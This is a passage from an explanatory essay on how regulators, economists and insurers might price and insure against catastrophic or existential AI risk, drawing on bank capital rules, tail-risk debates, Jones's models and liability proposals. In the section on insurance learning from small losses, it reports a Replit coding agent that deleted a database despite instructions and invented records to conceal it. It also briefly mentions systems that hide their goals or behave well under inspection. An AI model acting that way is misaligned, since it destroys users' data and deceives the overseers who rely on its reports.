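| $1 trillion | Once in 20,000 years | 10% |
| $100 trillion | Once in 2 million years | 20% |
| Unbounded | Never | Unlimited |

A loss of $100 trillion is somewhat less than a year of the world's output. Nobody should trust the estimate that an apparently affordable 20% of extra capital would make such a loss almost impossible. Fifty banks over 28 years provide at most about 1,400 years of experience, which is far too little to show what happens once in 2 million years. The Federal Reserve admitted that it had few observations of very large losses, that banks dropped out of the data when they failed, and that government rescues had made some losses smaller.

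Capital would also be the wrong protection, because an AI developer with no debts could still lose control of its system. Its capital might compensate the victims of a limited accident, and the prospect of losing that money might make its owners more careful, but the money itself would not restrain the system.

If ruin counts as an unbounded loss, the only acceptable probability is zero. No capital surcharge could reduce the probability to zero even at a bank, because a bank cannot fund more than 100% of its assets with capital. It still makes sense to require that more damaging failures be rarer, and a regulator could apply that principle directly to the chance of an AI accident. But the regulator would need a way to measure that chance, and there is no record of past losses of control to fit a curve to.

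Even for banks, the measure of damage is rough. In *TCH Publishes Research Note* (2016), the Clearing House objects that the Federal Reserve never estimated the losses each bank's failure would cause, and instead assumed they were proportional to a score based on features such as size. The Clearing House represents large banks, which had an interest in lower surcharges, but the Federal Reserve conceded that the assumption was a simplification. It thought damage probably rises faster than the scores, so the largest banks' surcharges might be too low.

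In March 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposed adjusting one of the surcharge's two scales every year for inflation and economic growth, so that a bank growing in line with the economy would not seem more dangerous. The rule was not yet final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified that she expected it to be finished shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The adjustment makes sense for banks because a richer country can absorb a larger failure, but growth would give no such protection against ruin, since a richer civilization would have more to lose.

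### Pricing ruin as lost output

One way to avoid an unbounded loss is to count only the output that ruin would destroy. Regulators have good estimates of lost output for banking crises. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) collected studies of how much output countries lost in past crises, including losses in later years. It discounted later losses at 5% a year, so output worth 105 next year counts the same as 100 today.

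At that rate, a permanent loss of 3% of output adds up to 63% of one year's output. Losing all output forever, starting now, adds up to 21 years of output, assuming output would otherwise have stayed constant.

| What is lost | Total loss, as a share of one year's output |
|---|---|
| Typical banking crisis, if output fully recovers | 19% |
| Typical banking crisis, across all comparable studies | 63% |
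| Typical banking crisis, in studies that allow for permanent damage | 158% |
| The crisis of 2007–09, worldwide, on the highest estimate | 350% |
| All future output | 2,100% |

By this measure, the end of civilization would be only six times as bad as the highest estimate for the crisis of 2007–09. The committee's method of weighing capital against crises shows what a regulator might do with such a figure. It estimated that each extra percentage point of capital reduces yearly output by 0.09%, because loans become more expensive. The benefit in the next table is the fall in the yearly chance of a crisis multiplied by a loss of 63%.

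| Increase in capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Benefit, as a share of yearly output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 8% | Falls from 4.6% to 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 10% to 11% | Falls from 1.4% to 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| 12% to 13% | Falls from 0.7% to 0.5% | 0.13% | 0.09% |
| 13% to 14% | Falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

Raising the capital ratio beyond 13% costs more than it is worth. The Federal Reserve also cites 13% as the ratio at which the study finds the largest net benefit. At that ratio, the country still has a 0.5% chance of a banking crisis each year, the same as the yearly risk to the imaginary civilization above. A regulator can reasonably stop there because the country would recover from a crisis, or at least carry on somewhat poorer.

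The expected loss from such a crisis is 0.5% of 63%, or about 0.3% of a year's output. Ruin that cost 2,100% of a year's output would have the same expected loss if its yearly chance were 0.015%, or about once in 6,700 years. If ruin meant the extinction of 8 billion people, that chance would mean an average of 1.2 million deaths a year, which few people would accept in exchange for slightly cheaper loans.

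The main omission from the calculation above is how much people value staying alive. It counts only the output they would have produced, which values each death at 21 years' output per person. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, which is more than a century's output per person.

Discounting also gives almost no weight to the distant future. At 5% a year, everything that people would produce after the first century counts for about eight weeks of today's output. That may be reasonable for an investor who could put the money elsewhere, but it is harder to defend as a judgment about people who would never be born, or about everything they might have done.

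The total is also very sensitive to economic growth. If output would have grown at 3% a year, losing all of it would count as losing about 52 years' worth rather than 21. If it would have grown at 5% or more, the total would be infinite, so someone who expected AI to speed up growth that much could end up with the result this method was meant to avoid.

Finally, the committee points out that governments intervened heavily in the crises behind its figures, and that the losses would probably have been much higher otherwise. Data from rescued economies cannot show how large the losses would be if nobody were left to carry out a rescue.

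### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) found that the expected harm from a danger can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. This happens when the probability of a loss falls too slowly as losses get worse. Economists call this result his "dismal theorem".

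As a simplified example, suppose that a fall in consumption to a share *c* of its current level does harm of 1/*c* − 1. Losing half of consumption then does harm of 1, and losing three-quarters does harm of 3. With a "thin tail", each further halving of consumption is one-tenth as likely as the one before, and with a "fat tail", it is half as likely.

| Consumption falls to | Harm | Thin tail: chance | Chance × harm | Fat tail: chance | Chance × harm |
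|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.003 | 0.5% | 0.015 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.01% | 0.0007 | 0.25% | 0.0175 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 0.125% | 0.0188 |
| All rows, continued forever | | 1.1% | 0.014 | 2% | Infinite |

The chance of any loss is small in both cases. But with the fat tail, each additional row adds nearly 0.02 to the expected harm, so the total never stops growing.

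Weitzman argued that ignorance can raise the probability we should assign to extreme outcomes. Someone who has seen only a few outcomes does not know how widely they vary, and has to allow for the possibility that they vary much more than they have so far. He showed that more observations reduce this problem but do not remove it. He concluded that in climate policy this uncertainty could easily matter more than the choice of discount rate, which economists had argued about for years.

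William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who built some of the best-known models of climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who saw harm this way would give up nearly everything they had to avoid the tiniest chance of the worst outcome, which nobody does.

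The example supports his objection. After ten rows, consumption has fallen to about a thousandth of its present level, or some $13 a year for the average person. Everyone would have starved well before that, so the later rows describe levels of poverty that cannot exist. Expected harm is 0.18 if the calculation stops after ten rows and 0.38 if it stops after twenty. Both figures are finite, but the second is about twice the first, entirely because of those impossible rows.

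Weitzman had himself set a limit on the harm, based on how much people value staying alive, and he did not think anyone should spend an infinite amount. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he defended his argument that an economist who reports a precise answer may be hiding how much it depends on an arbitrary choice about the worst cases. Nordhaus's objection removes the infinity but not this problem, because somebody still has to choose the limit.

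For AI, uncertainty about the probability may matter more than the exact shape of the tail. Suppose a developer calculates that its new system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin, and that the calculation is 90% likely to be right. If it is wrong, the chance is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it because the calculation might be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, makes this argument about very small risks. The physicists who underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb made this kind of mistake. A regulator should therefore care more about how a developer reached its figure than about how small the figure is.

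### Taleb's rule against collective ruin

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, would rather not calculate at all when an action might cause worldwide ruin. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) separate harm that stays local from harm that spreads everywhere and cannot be undone. They think cost-benefit analysis works well for local harm, because a mistake has limited consequences. They would forbid an action that might cause worldwide ruin until its supporters show with near certainty that it is safe.

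They also distinguish the ruin of an individual from the ruin of everyone. A farmer who bets his farm may be foolish, but the choice is largely his own, and other farmers will carry on if he loses. A policy maker who takes the same kind of bet with a whole society has no right to treat it as a personal preference. British regulators tolerate the failure of one bank but not of the system for a similar reason.

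Their mathematical argument measures harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Permanent destruction therefore counts as infinite harm, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. They add that people who keep taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, so any genuine risk of ruin should be treated as inevitable. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, for example, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures.

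The argument about repetition is correct if people keep taking the same risk, but it does not apply if they take the risk only once or if it shrinks quickly enough. The claim that the harm is infinite is also doubtful. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, so unless people leave, extinction would deprive them of a finite, though enormous, stretch of time. If the loss is finite, its probability should be very low but need not be zero.

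Taleb and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that experience cannot prove the absence of ruin. They point out that data from the calm decades before 2008 misled people about the danger of a financial crisis. But they rely on experience themselves when they treat natural risks as practically zero because life on Earth has survived for over 3 billion years. If life had not survived, nobody would be here to observe that. The Federal Reserve's data on banks had a milder version of this problem, since failed banks had dropped out of it.

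It can also be hard to tell which actions threaten everyone. Taleb and colleagues conclude that nuclear energy carries comparatively limited risks, but that genetically modified crops need severe restrictions because they could spread harm through the world's ecosystems. Yet in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. Taleb could answer that evidence of harm might come too late, but he could say the same of almost any new technology that spreads. Their rule therefore needs a separate explanation of how ruin would happen. For AI, the arguments about loss of control include such an explanation, although experts disagree about how plausible it is.

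### When caution carries its own risk

Critics of precaution often say that a ban on every risk of ruin would forbid everything. Taleb and colleagues reply that their rule applies only to worldwide, irreversible harm, so people can still drive cars, start businesses and open banks. This limit deals with most everyday decisions, but it does not help when every choice, including the cautious one, carries some risk of ruin.

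AI could be such a case. It might help people detect new pathogens and develop vaccines in time to stop an engineered pandemic, so delaying AI could leave people exposed to that risk for longer. If developing AI and delaying it could both lead to ruin, and ruin is infinitely bad, then the expected harm of each is infinite. A strict ban on risking ruin would forbid both, although people have to do one or the other.

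They could choose the option with the lower total probability of ruin. In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century is about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. The pandemic figure is equivalent to about 0.034% a year. Even if AI would remove that danger completely, delaying it for ten years would add only about 0.34 percentage points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile if developers could use it to lower the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.6%.

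These are one philosopher's guesses, but the comparison shows that the two sides would need to argue about how much a delay would reduce AI's risk. If the extra decade would reduce it by only 0.1 points, because developers wasted the time or less careful ones carried on, the delay would do more harm than good. AI's possible role in stopping asteroids is a much weaker reason to hurry, since Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 per century.

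Minimizing the probability of ruin gives a usable answer here because the rule compares two finite probabilities. It would give strange answers in other cases, since people who cared only about minimizing that probability would accept permanent poverty to reduce it from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion. To avoid this, they have to decide how much a reduction in risk is worth, which requires a cost-benefit calculation.

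### Several catastrophes at once

Such a calculation gets more complicated when society faces several dangers. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, shows that it can be a mistake to prevent them all, even if preventing each one on its own would be worth the cost.

Suppose two dangers threaten to make people much poorer. People would give up as much as 30% of their consumption forever to remove either one alone, and doing so costs 25%, so removing either one alone is worthwhile. But after removing one, people can expect to be better off in future, so the other danger would hurt them less. In a version of Martin and Pindyck's model in which harm rises as in the Weitzman example, they would then give up only about 23% of what they had left to remove the second. Removing it still costs 25%, so they should remove only one.

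Costs this large are unusual, and the effect is negligible for small projects. The result matters because people who worry about a particular catastrophe tend to compare paying to prevent it with doing nothing. A government that accepted each such case separately, for AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, could commit to spending far more than its citizens would want.

With extinction, by contrast, reducing one risk makes it more worthwhile to reduce the others, because people are more likely to be around to benefit. Suppose a civilization faces two independent dangers, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of ending it. It can expect to last about 100 years. Removing one danger doubles that to 200 years, and removing the other as well means that neither limits how long it lasts. A government that treated extinction as an especially large loss of income could therefore rank its priorities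 in the wrong order.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this sort of calculation to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, which uses illustrative numbers, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends the risk but leaves people with the higher consumption.

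People should continue as long as they value another year's growth more than avoiding the added risk. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. Jones starts with a value of six times yearly consumption, roughly what people's choices about dangerous jobs and safety equipment imply. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less relative to the value of a year of life, so they become less willing to take the risk.

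How quickly this happens depends on how much people enjoy additional wealth.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | How long to use AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before it | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Half as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |
| A quarter as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2% |

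Economists have used all of these assumptions, and all fit much of what people do in ordinary life. They imply very different AI policies because the model applies them to levels of wealth nobody has experienced. In the first row, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in income. In the others, they stop using AI after a few years because more wealth would do them little good.

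The gap grows if AI could immediately give people unlimited wealth. Under the first row's assumption, they should accept any risk short of certain death. Under the second row's assumption, even unlimited wealth would raise their well-being by only a sixth, so they should refuse any risk above about 14%.

Jones also considers the possibility that AI helps people live longer. This can make much larger risks acceptable, since extinction and medical progress both affect how many years people live. If AI would double everyone's remaining life, someone who cared only about years lived by people alive today would accept almost a 50% chance of immediate extinction. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept much less, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

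In the model, society can stop safely whenever it wants, which may make the gamble look better than it is. If the danger remained after people stopped building new systems, or if competing developers would not stop, people would have to accept more risk for the same growth. The model also fixes the risk at 1% a year, so neither spending on safety nor waiting can make AI safer.

Jones removed that second restriction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount would justify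 spending around 5% of output every year.

This would be worthwhile only if the money removed the risk, so Jones varied his assumptions, including how effective the spending might be. In most cases he found that the country should spend at least 1% of its output each year, and the average was over 8%. He gave no value to future generations, so these results weaken the common view that only people who care about the very distant future have reason to spend heavily on preventing AI catastrophe.

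The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much safety spending reduces risk. The Basel Committee could estimate how much an extra percentage point of capital reduces the chance of a banking crisis because countries had been through dozens of crises with different amounts of capital. Jones had to assume how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the chance of extinction.

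## 2023 to 2026: Liability, insurance and public guarantees for AI developers

Jones calculated how much a country should spend to prevent an AI catastrophe. Liability law could instead make developers bear that cost. A company that must compensate everyone it harms has an incentive to adopt any safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. That incentive weakens when the harm would exceed the company's assets, and since 2023 lawyers, economists and insurers have proposed several ways to restore it.

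### A developer that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages for which it is liable. Suppose a developer worth 100 runs a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm. Society's expected loss is 10 a year, but the developer can lose only the 100 it has, so its own expected loss is 1. If a safety measure costing 3 a year removed the danger, it would save society an expected 10 a year but save the developer only 1, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

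| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the measure | 10 | 1 |
| Yearly cost of the measure | 3 | 3 |
| Net gain from adopting it | 7 | −2 |

A catastrophe can do more damage than a company is worth. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) notes that Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage and that COVID-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any company is worth.

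Unlimited liability does not ensure that a firm can pay for the damage it causes. Japanese law made nuclear operators liable without limit, but required them to arrange cover of only ¥120 billion for each plant. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the government's estimate of the total cost rose above ¥20 trillion. TEPCO, the operator, could not pay, so the state supplied the money and took control of the company in 2012.

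Compulsory insurance can help with smaller accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence that companies take less care over environmental damage they could never pay for, and a study of oil and gas drilling in which compulsory insurance helped. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems and would gain if such insurance were compulsory, although it did not fund his article.

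The proposals for AI differ in who would pay and when.

| Proposal | Paid before a catastrophe | Paid after it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damages for small accidents | The developer pays after each small accident | Whatever the developer has left |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays premiums | The insurer pays claims, up to a limit |
| Shared liability | Nothing | Other developers pay what the responsible one cannot |
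| Government cover | The developer pays fees | The government compensates victims |
| "Apocalypse insurance" | The developer pays for the risk itself | Nothing |

Civilizational ruin would make the payments in the last column impossible or worthless, so only charges due beforehand can give a developer a financial reason to avoid it. Somebody has to set those charges before any such loss has occurred.

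### Extra damages for small accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposed in January 2024 that courts add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's actual loss, when a small AI accident reveals a danger that could have led to something far worse. This would make developers pay for the risk of catastrophes whose full damages they could never afford.

Suppose the developer in the example also has one small accident a year, which does harm of 1. Its expected payment for a catastrophe is 9 less than the expected harm. If the court adds 9 to the damages for each small accident, the developer's total expected payments equal the total expected harm. The developer will then want the safety measure, provided that the measure also prevents the small accidents.

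That condition may not hold. The developer might prevent the small accidents with a cheap filter, and so escape the punitive damages, without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A system that hid its goals until it could win would also cause no accidents beforehand that revealed the danger.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts would have to guess how closely small accidents and catastrophes are related, and that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. The damages might also violate the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. The ratio of 9 in the example is just within that limit, but a catastrophe ten times as large would require a ratio of 99.

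Weil's proposal does collect money while the developer still exists. It would suit dangers that first appear in minor ways, such as poor computer security.

### Insurance on the nuclear model

The early American nuclear industry had a similar problem. Insurers would not fully cover reactors, and electricity companies would not build them without full cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the companies' liability and had the government cover losses beyond what private insurers would pay.

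Today a US reactor operator buys about $500 million of cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. If an accident costs more, every US reactor operator must contribute afterwards. Together, the insurance and these contributions come to about $16 billion, and liability ends there unless Congress decides otherwise.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers. They would have to pay for catastrophic accidents even if they had not been careless, and victims could claim only against them, not their suppliers or customers. Liability would be capped to keep premiums affordable, but well above what the developer could pay by itself. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care.

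Insurance changes the developer's decision by turning a possible future loss into a premium due now. In the example, suppose the developer must buy cover of 400, and the insurer charges the 4 a year it expects to pay out. If the insurer waives the premium for developers that adopt the safety measure, the measure saves the developer 4 in premiums and 1 in its own expected losses, which is more than the measure's cost of 3. If the insurer cannot tell who has adopted the measure, everyone pays the same premium, and the measure again saves the developer only 1.

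Trout also expects the developers that most underestimate the danger to invest the most and pull ahead. A premium set by an outsider would correct some of their optimism.

Insurers therefore need to inspect what they insure. American Nuclear Insurers sends its nuclear engineers to the plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. The operators also own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive was dismissed as a result.

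The most admired part of the nuclear system was a response to an accident that the industry survived. The operators founded the institute and their own insurer only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor partly melted down. American Nuclear Insurers already covered the plant. Trout acknowledges that this supports the skeptics, although nobody can know how many accidents the company's inspections had prevented.

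Government charges can also fail to encourage safety. The fee that American nuclear operators once paid for government cover depended only on a plant's maximum power, so running a reactor more safely did not lower it.

### How much private insurers can cover

Trout estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and asked in 2025 which AI developers could pay that much themselves. The largest policies cover a few billion dollars for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, and some companies hold several. American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expected to need for claims, but that money must also cover unexpected losses from hurricanes, fires and car accidents.

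| Developer | What Trout reported in 2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, with large losses | Perhaps, if investors supplied more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, with large losses | Perhaps, if investors supplied more money |
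| Mistral, Cohere | Yearly revenue of $30 million and $100 million | Probably not |

The startups' figures soon went out of date, and the largest developers now look more able to pass the test than they did in 2025. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. However, a catastrophe might cause that valuation to collapse just when the company needed to raise money.

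Trout had expected the industry's main problem to be that developers could not pay for the harm they caused, but the exercise changed his mind. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks the race for market share, overconfidence and the temptation to let competitors pay for safety research distort their decisions more.

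He would require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, since that insurer would have little reason to challenge its parent. The developers could form a joint insurer, and the government could threaten to make ordinary insurance companies provide the cover if they failed to agree.

Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies up to a few hundred million dollars, and that the market would probably fail above about $500 million. At 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $200 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, so the premium would be about 0.3% of that. A discount on such a small premium would hardly persuade a developer to delay an important model.

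The insurer's power to refuse cover would matter much more, because a developer without cover could not legally operate. The insurer would in effect be issuing licenses. A government agency could do that too, but Trout argues for an insurer because it would have its own money at stake and perhaps better access to the developers' engineers.

In July 2026, more than thirty researchers, insurers and AI company employees examined larger losses in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that catastrophes costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not overwhelm them. There is almost no private cover for losses above that. They think insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, but governments would have to provide most of the cover. They also accept that no institution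 can insure against extinction.

### What insurers have done since 2025

Most insurance against AI accidents comes from policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. If a business is insured against negligence or cyberattacks under such a policy, the insurer might have to pay when an AI system causes the loss. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, these policies accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. The insurers had not charged for the risk and often did not know how much of it they had.

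Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, produced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Even without these exclusions, the worst AI accidents would have been largely uninsured, because ordinary policies already tend to exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payout for any one claim.

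Other companies, including Munich Re, Chubb and several startups, have started selling insurance designed for AI. When Trout surveyed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium accidents, such as a system giving a customer wrong information.

Insurers have good reason to worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 claim. It expects to pay $100 a year. If the claims are independent, it will seldom pay more than $200. If every customer depends on the same AI model, and one fault would affect them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10,000 in the other. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so the real market somewhat resembles the second case.

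Exclusions protect insurers from such a loss, but leave their customers or the public to bear it. They also make the risk visible, which gives businesses a reason to examine a system more carefully before they install it. Withdrawing cover could do more damage if it happened suddenly after a disaster. Lenders and aircraft owners required insurance, so when insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government stepped in.

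### Making other developers pay

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He takes the idea from the American funds through which insurers pay the customers of a failed competitor. Riskier developers would owe more, under a formula that might use their computing power, the size of their models and their AI revenue.

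Suppose the developer worth 100 has four competitors worth 300 each. If it causes a loss of 1,000, it pays 100 and each competitor pays 225. Because each could lose so much through another's mistake, they would all have reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on minimum standards. Friedman would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary.

But an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every developer. If the competitors' value fell by half, they would have 600 between them, and 300 of the loss would remain unpaid. A deposit insurance fund has the same weakness when many banks fail together, as Iceland's banks did.

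Friedman also considers whether developers might take more risk if others would share the bill. He would normally make the responsible company spend all its own money first, so that it had as much to lose as before. But he would allow exceptions, for example if the company were close to an important discovery in AI safety and its bankruptcy might put its staff and technology in worse hands. A company that expected an exception would have less reason to be careful, so he suggests treating the others' contributions as a loan.

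Under a similar scheme, American nuclear operators have had to contribute since 1975 after any accident too large for the first layer of insurance. Trout points out that they did not create an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums to a shared insurer in advance. This is only one industry, but it suggests that the prospect of sharing the cost of an accident may not change companies' behavior much while the accident seems unlikely.

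### Fees for the risk itself

Under Trout's proposal for government cover, a developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on the computing power used in training and how dangerous experts expected the model to be. The government would promise to compensate victims of disasters too large for private insurers. He concedes in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so only the fee would have any effect on the risk of ruin.

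The fee needs a probability, and the people who know most about a model often work for the company that would pay. Trout would survey independent experts as well as developers, leave out each company's own estimates when setting its fee, and pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The main part of the payment depends on

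ln(share who gave that answer ÷ share whom respondents predicted would give it)

Suppose respondents are asked whether a model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a given disaster. If 40% answer yes but respondents had predicted 25% on average, "yes" scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.47, and "no" scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others do, so each respondent can expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly is then her best strategy, provided she expects most others to be honest too.

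The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but honest answers can still be wrong. The physicists who underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion had no reason to lie about it. If all the experts overlook the same danger, the survey results will contain the same mistake.

Trout would spend the fees on research that developers choose to support. The government would top up each project until its funding equaled the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If four developers gave $1 each, the government would add $12, for a total of $16. If one developer gave $4, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that helps several developers, which each might otherwise leave the others to fund. The fees could therefore reduce the risk of ruin, even though the promised compensation could not.

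In a 2023 essay, *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, Nate Soares argued that a saner world would make AI companies buy insurance against the apocalypse, at premiums that made reckless behavior unaffordable. He did not expect any government to require it. Nobody could collect on such a policy after an apocalypse, so the companies would in effect pay people beforehand for endangering them.

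The following table shows what a charge might be if each of 8 billion lives were valued at only $1 million and future generations were ignored.

| Chance that a new system causes extinction | Charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $80 trillion |

A leading developer could pay the first charge, but no company could pay the second, and the third equals most of the world's annual output. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI, while other experts regard the danger as speculative. These opinions concern AI in general rather than a particular system, but they differ so much that the charge could be a tolerable business expense or amount to a complete ban.

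The charge therefore doesn't require anyone to survive to pay it, but it does require a defensible estimate of the probability of ruin. An ordinary insurer that underestimates a risk loses money and raises its prices, but a government that undercharged for ruin might get no such warning, and would meanwhile have given the developer official permission to continue. A charge too low to amount to a ban could still be useful if developers could reduce it by showing that they had adopted specific protections, because an inspector can check whether a protection exists more easily than anyone can estimate how much it reduces the chance of extinction.

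### Whether insurance could prevent ruin indirectly

Trout argues that measures against insurable catastrophes should also reduce existential risk, to the extent that the two have the same causes. Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 they helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards, and they later paid for car crash tests. An AI insurer could demand that a developer secure its models against theft, monitor what its agents do and practice shutting them down. Each of these measures might help prevent a loss of control.

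Insurers can also learn from small losses. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from Replit that deleted a database despite instructions to make no changes, and invented about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. An insurer investigating a claim could find out why the agent disobeyed and hid what it had done, then require other customers to guard against the same fault.

But an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond the most it can be made to pay. Suppose it has covered a developer for $2 billion, and the developer can afford only one of two precautions. One would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, and the other would cut the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%.

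| Precaution | Lives saved on average each year | Claims the insurer avoids each year |
|---|---|---|
| Against the $2 billion accident | Perhaps none | $10 million |
| Against extinction | 8 million | Nothing, since nobody would be left to claim |

The insurer would recommend the first. A government could correct this by specifying precautions against ruin in the insurance requirement, but it would then have to know what those precautions are.

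Insurers also have a mixed record with unfamiliar dangers. Trout finds that they price risks reasonably well if they know what to worry about. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business interruption insurers had not planned for them and lost heavily, though Trout notes that governments and markets also failed to foresee the long lockdowns. An AI insurer might be useful just by listing ways people could lose control of a system, even though it could not price those risks reliably.

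Liability can make it harder to learn from accidents. A company that expects a lawsuit may have its lawyers keep an investigation secret, as has happened after cyberattacks. If courts punish only companies that fall below the industry's usual standards, an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer those standards to stay low. Trout and colleagues therefore propose that governments require reports of severe incidents and let companies report minor ones anonymously.

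An insurer with the power to refuse cover could be a useful second inspector for visible weaknesses, such as poor security or an untested shutdown procedure. This indirect benefit is least plausible for a system that behaves well under inspection because it is waiting for a better opportunity. The amount of cover is not a measure of how well society is protected from ruin.

### Public guarantees and bailouts

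Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had suggested the loan guarantee that Altman rejected in November 2025. She thought it could make AI chips cheaper to finance and let the company borrow more against them. She soon withdrew the suggestion, though OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

Suppose a developer buys chips for 100. Lenders will provide only 60 because the chips may lose value, so the developer's owners must supply 40. With a government guarantee, lenders might provide 80 at a lower interest rate. If the developer then fails and the chips sell for only 50, the loss is divided as follows.

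| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Owners lose | 40 | 20 |
| Lenders lose | 10 | 0 |
| Taxpayers lose | 0 | 30 |

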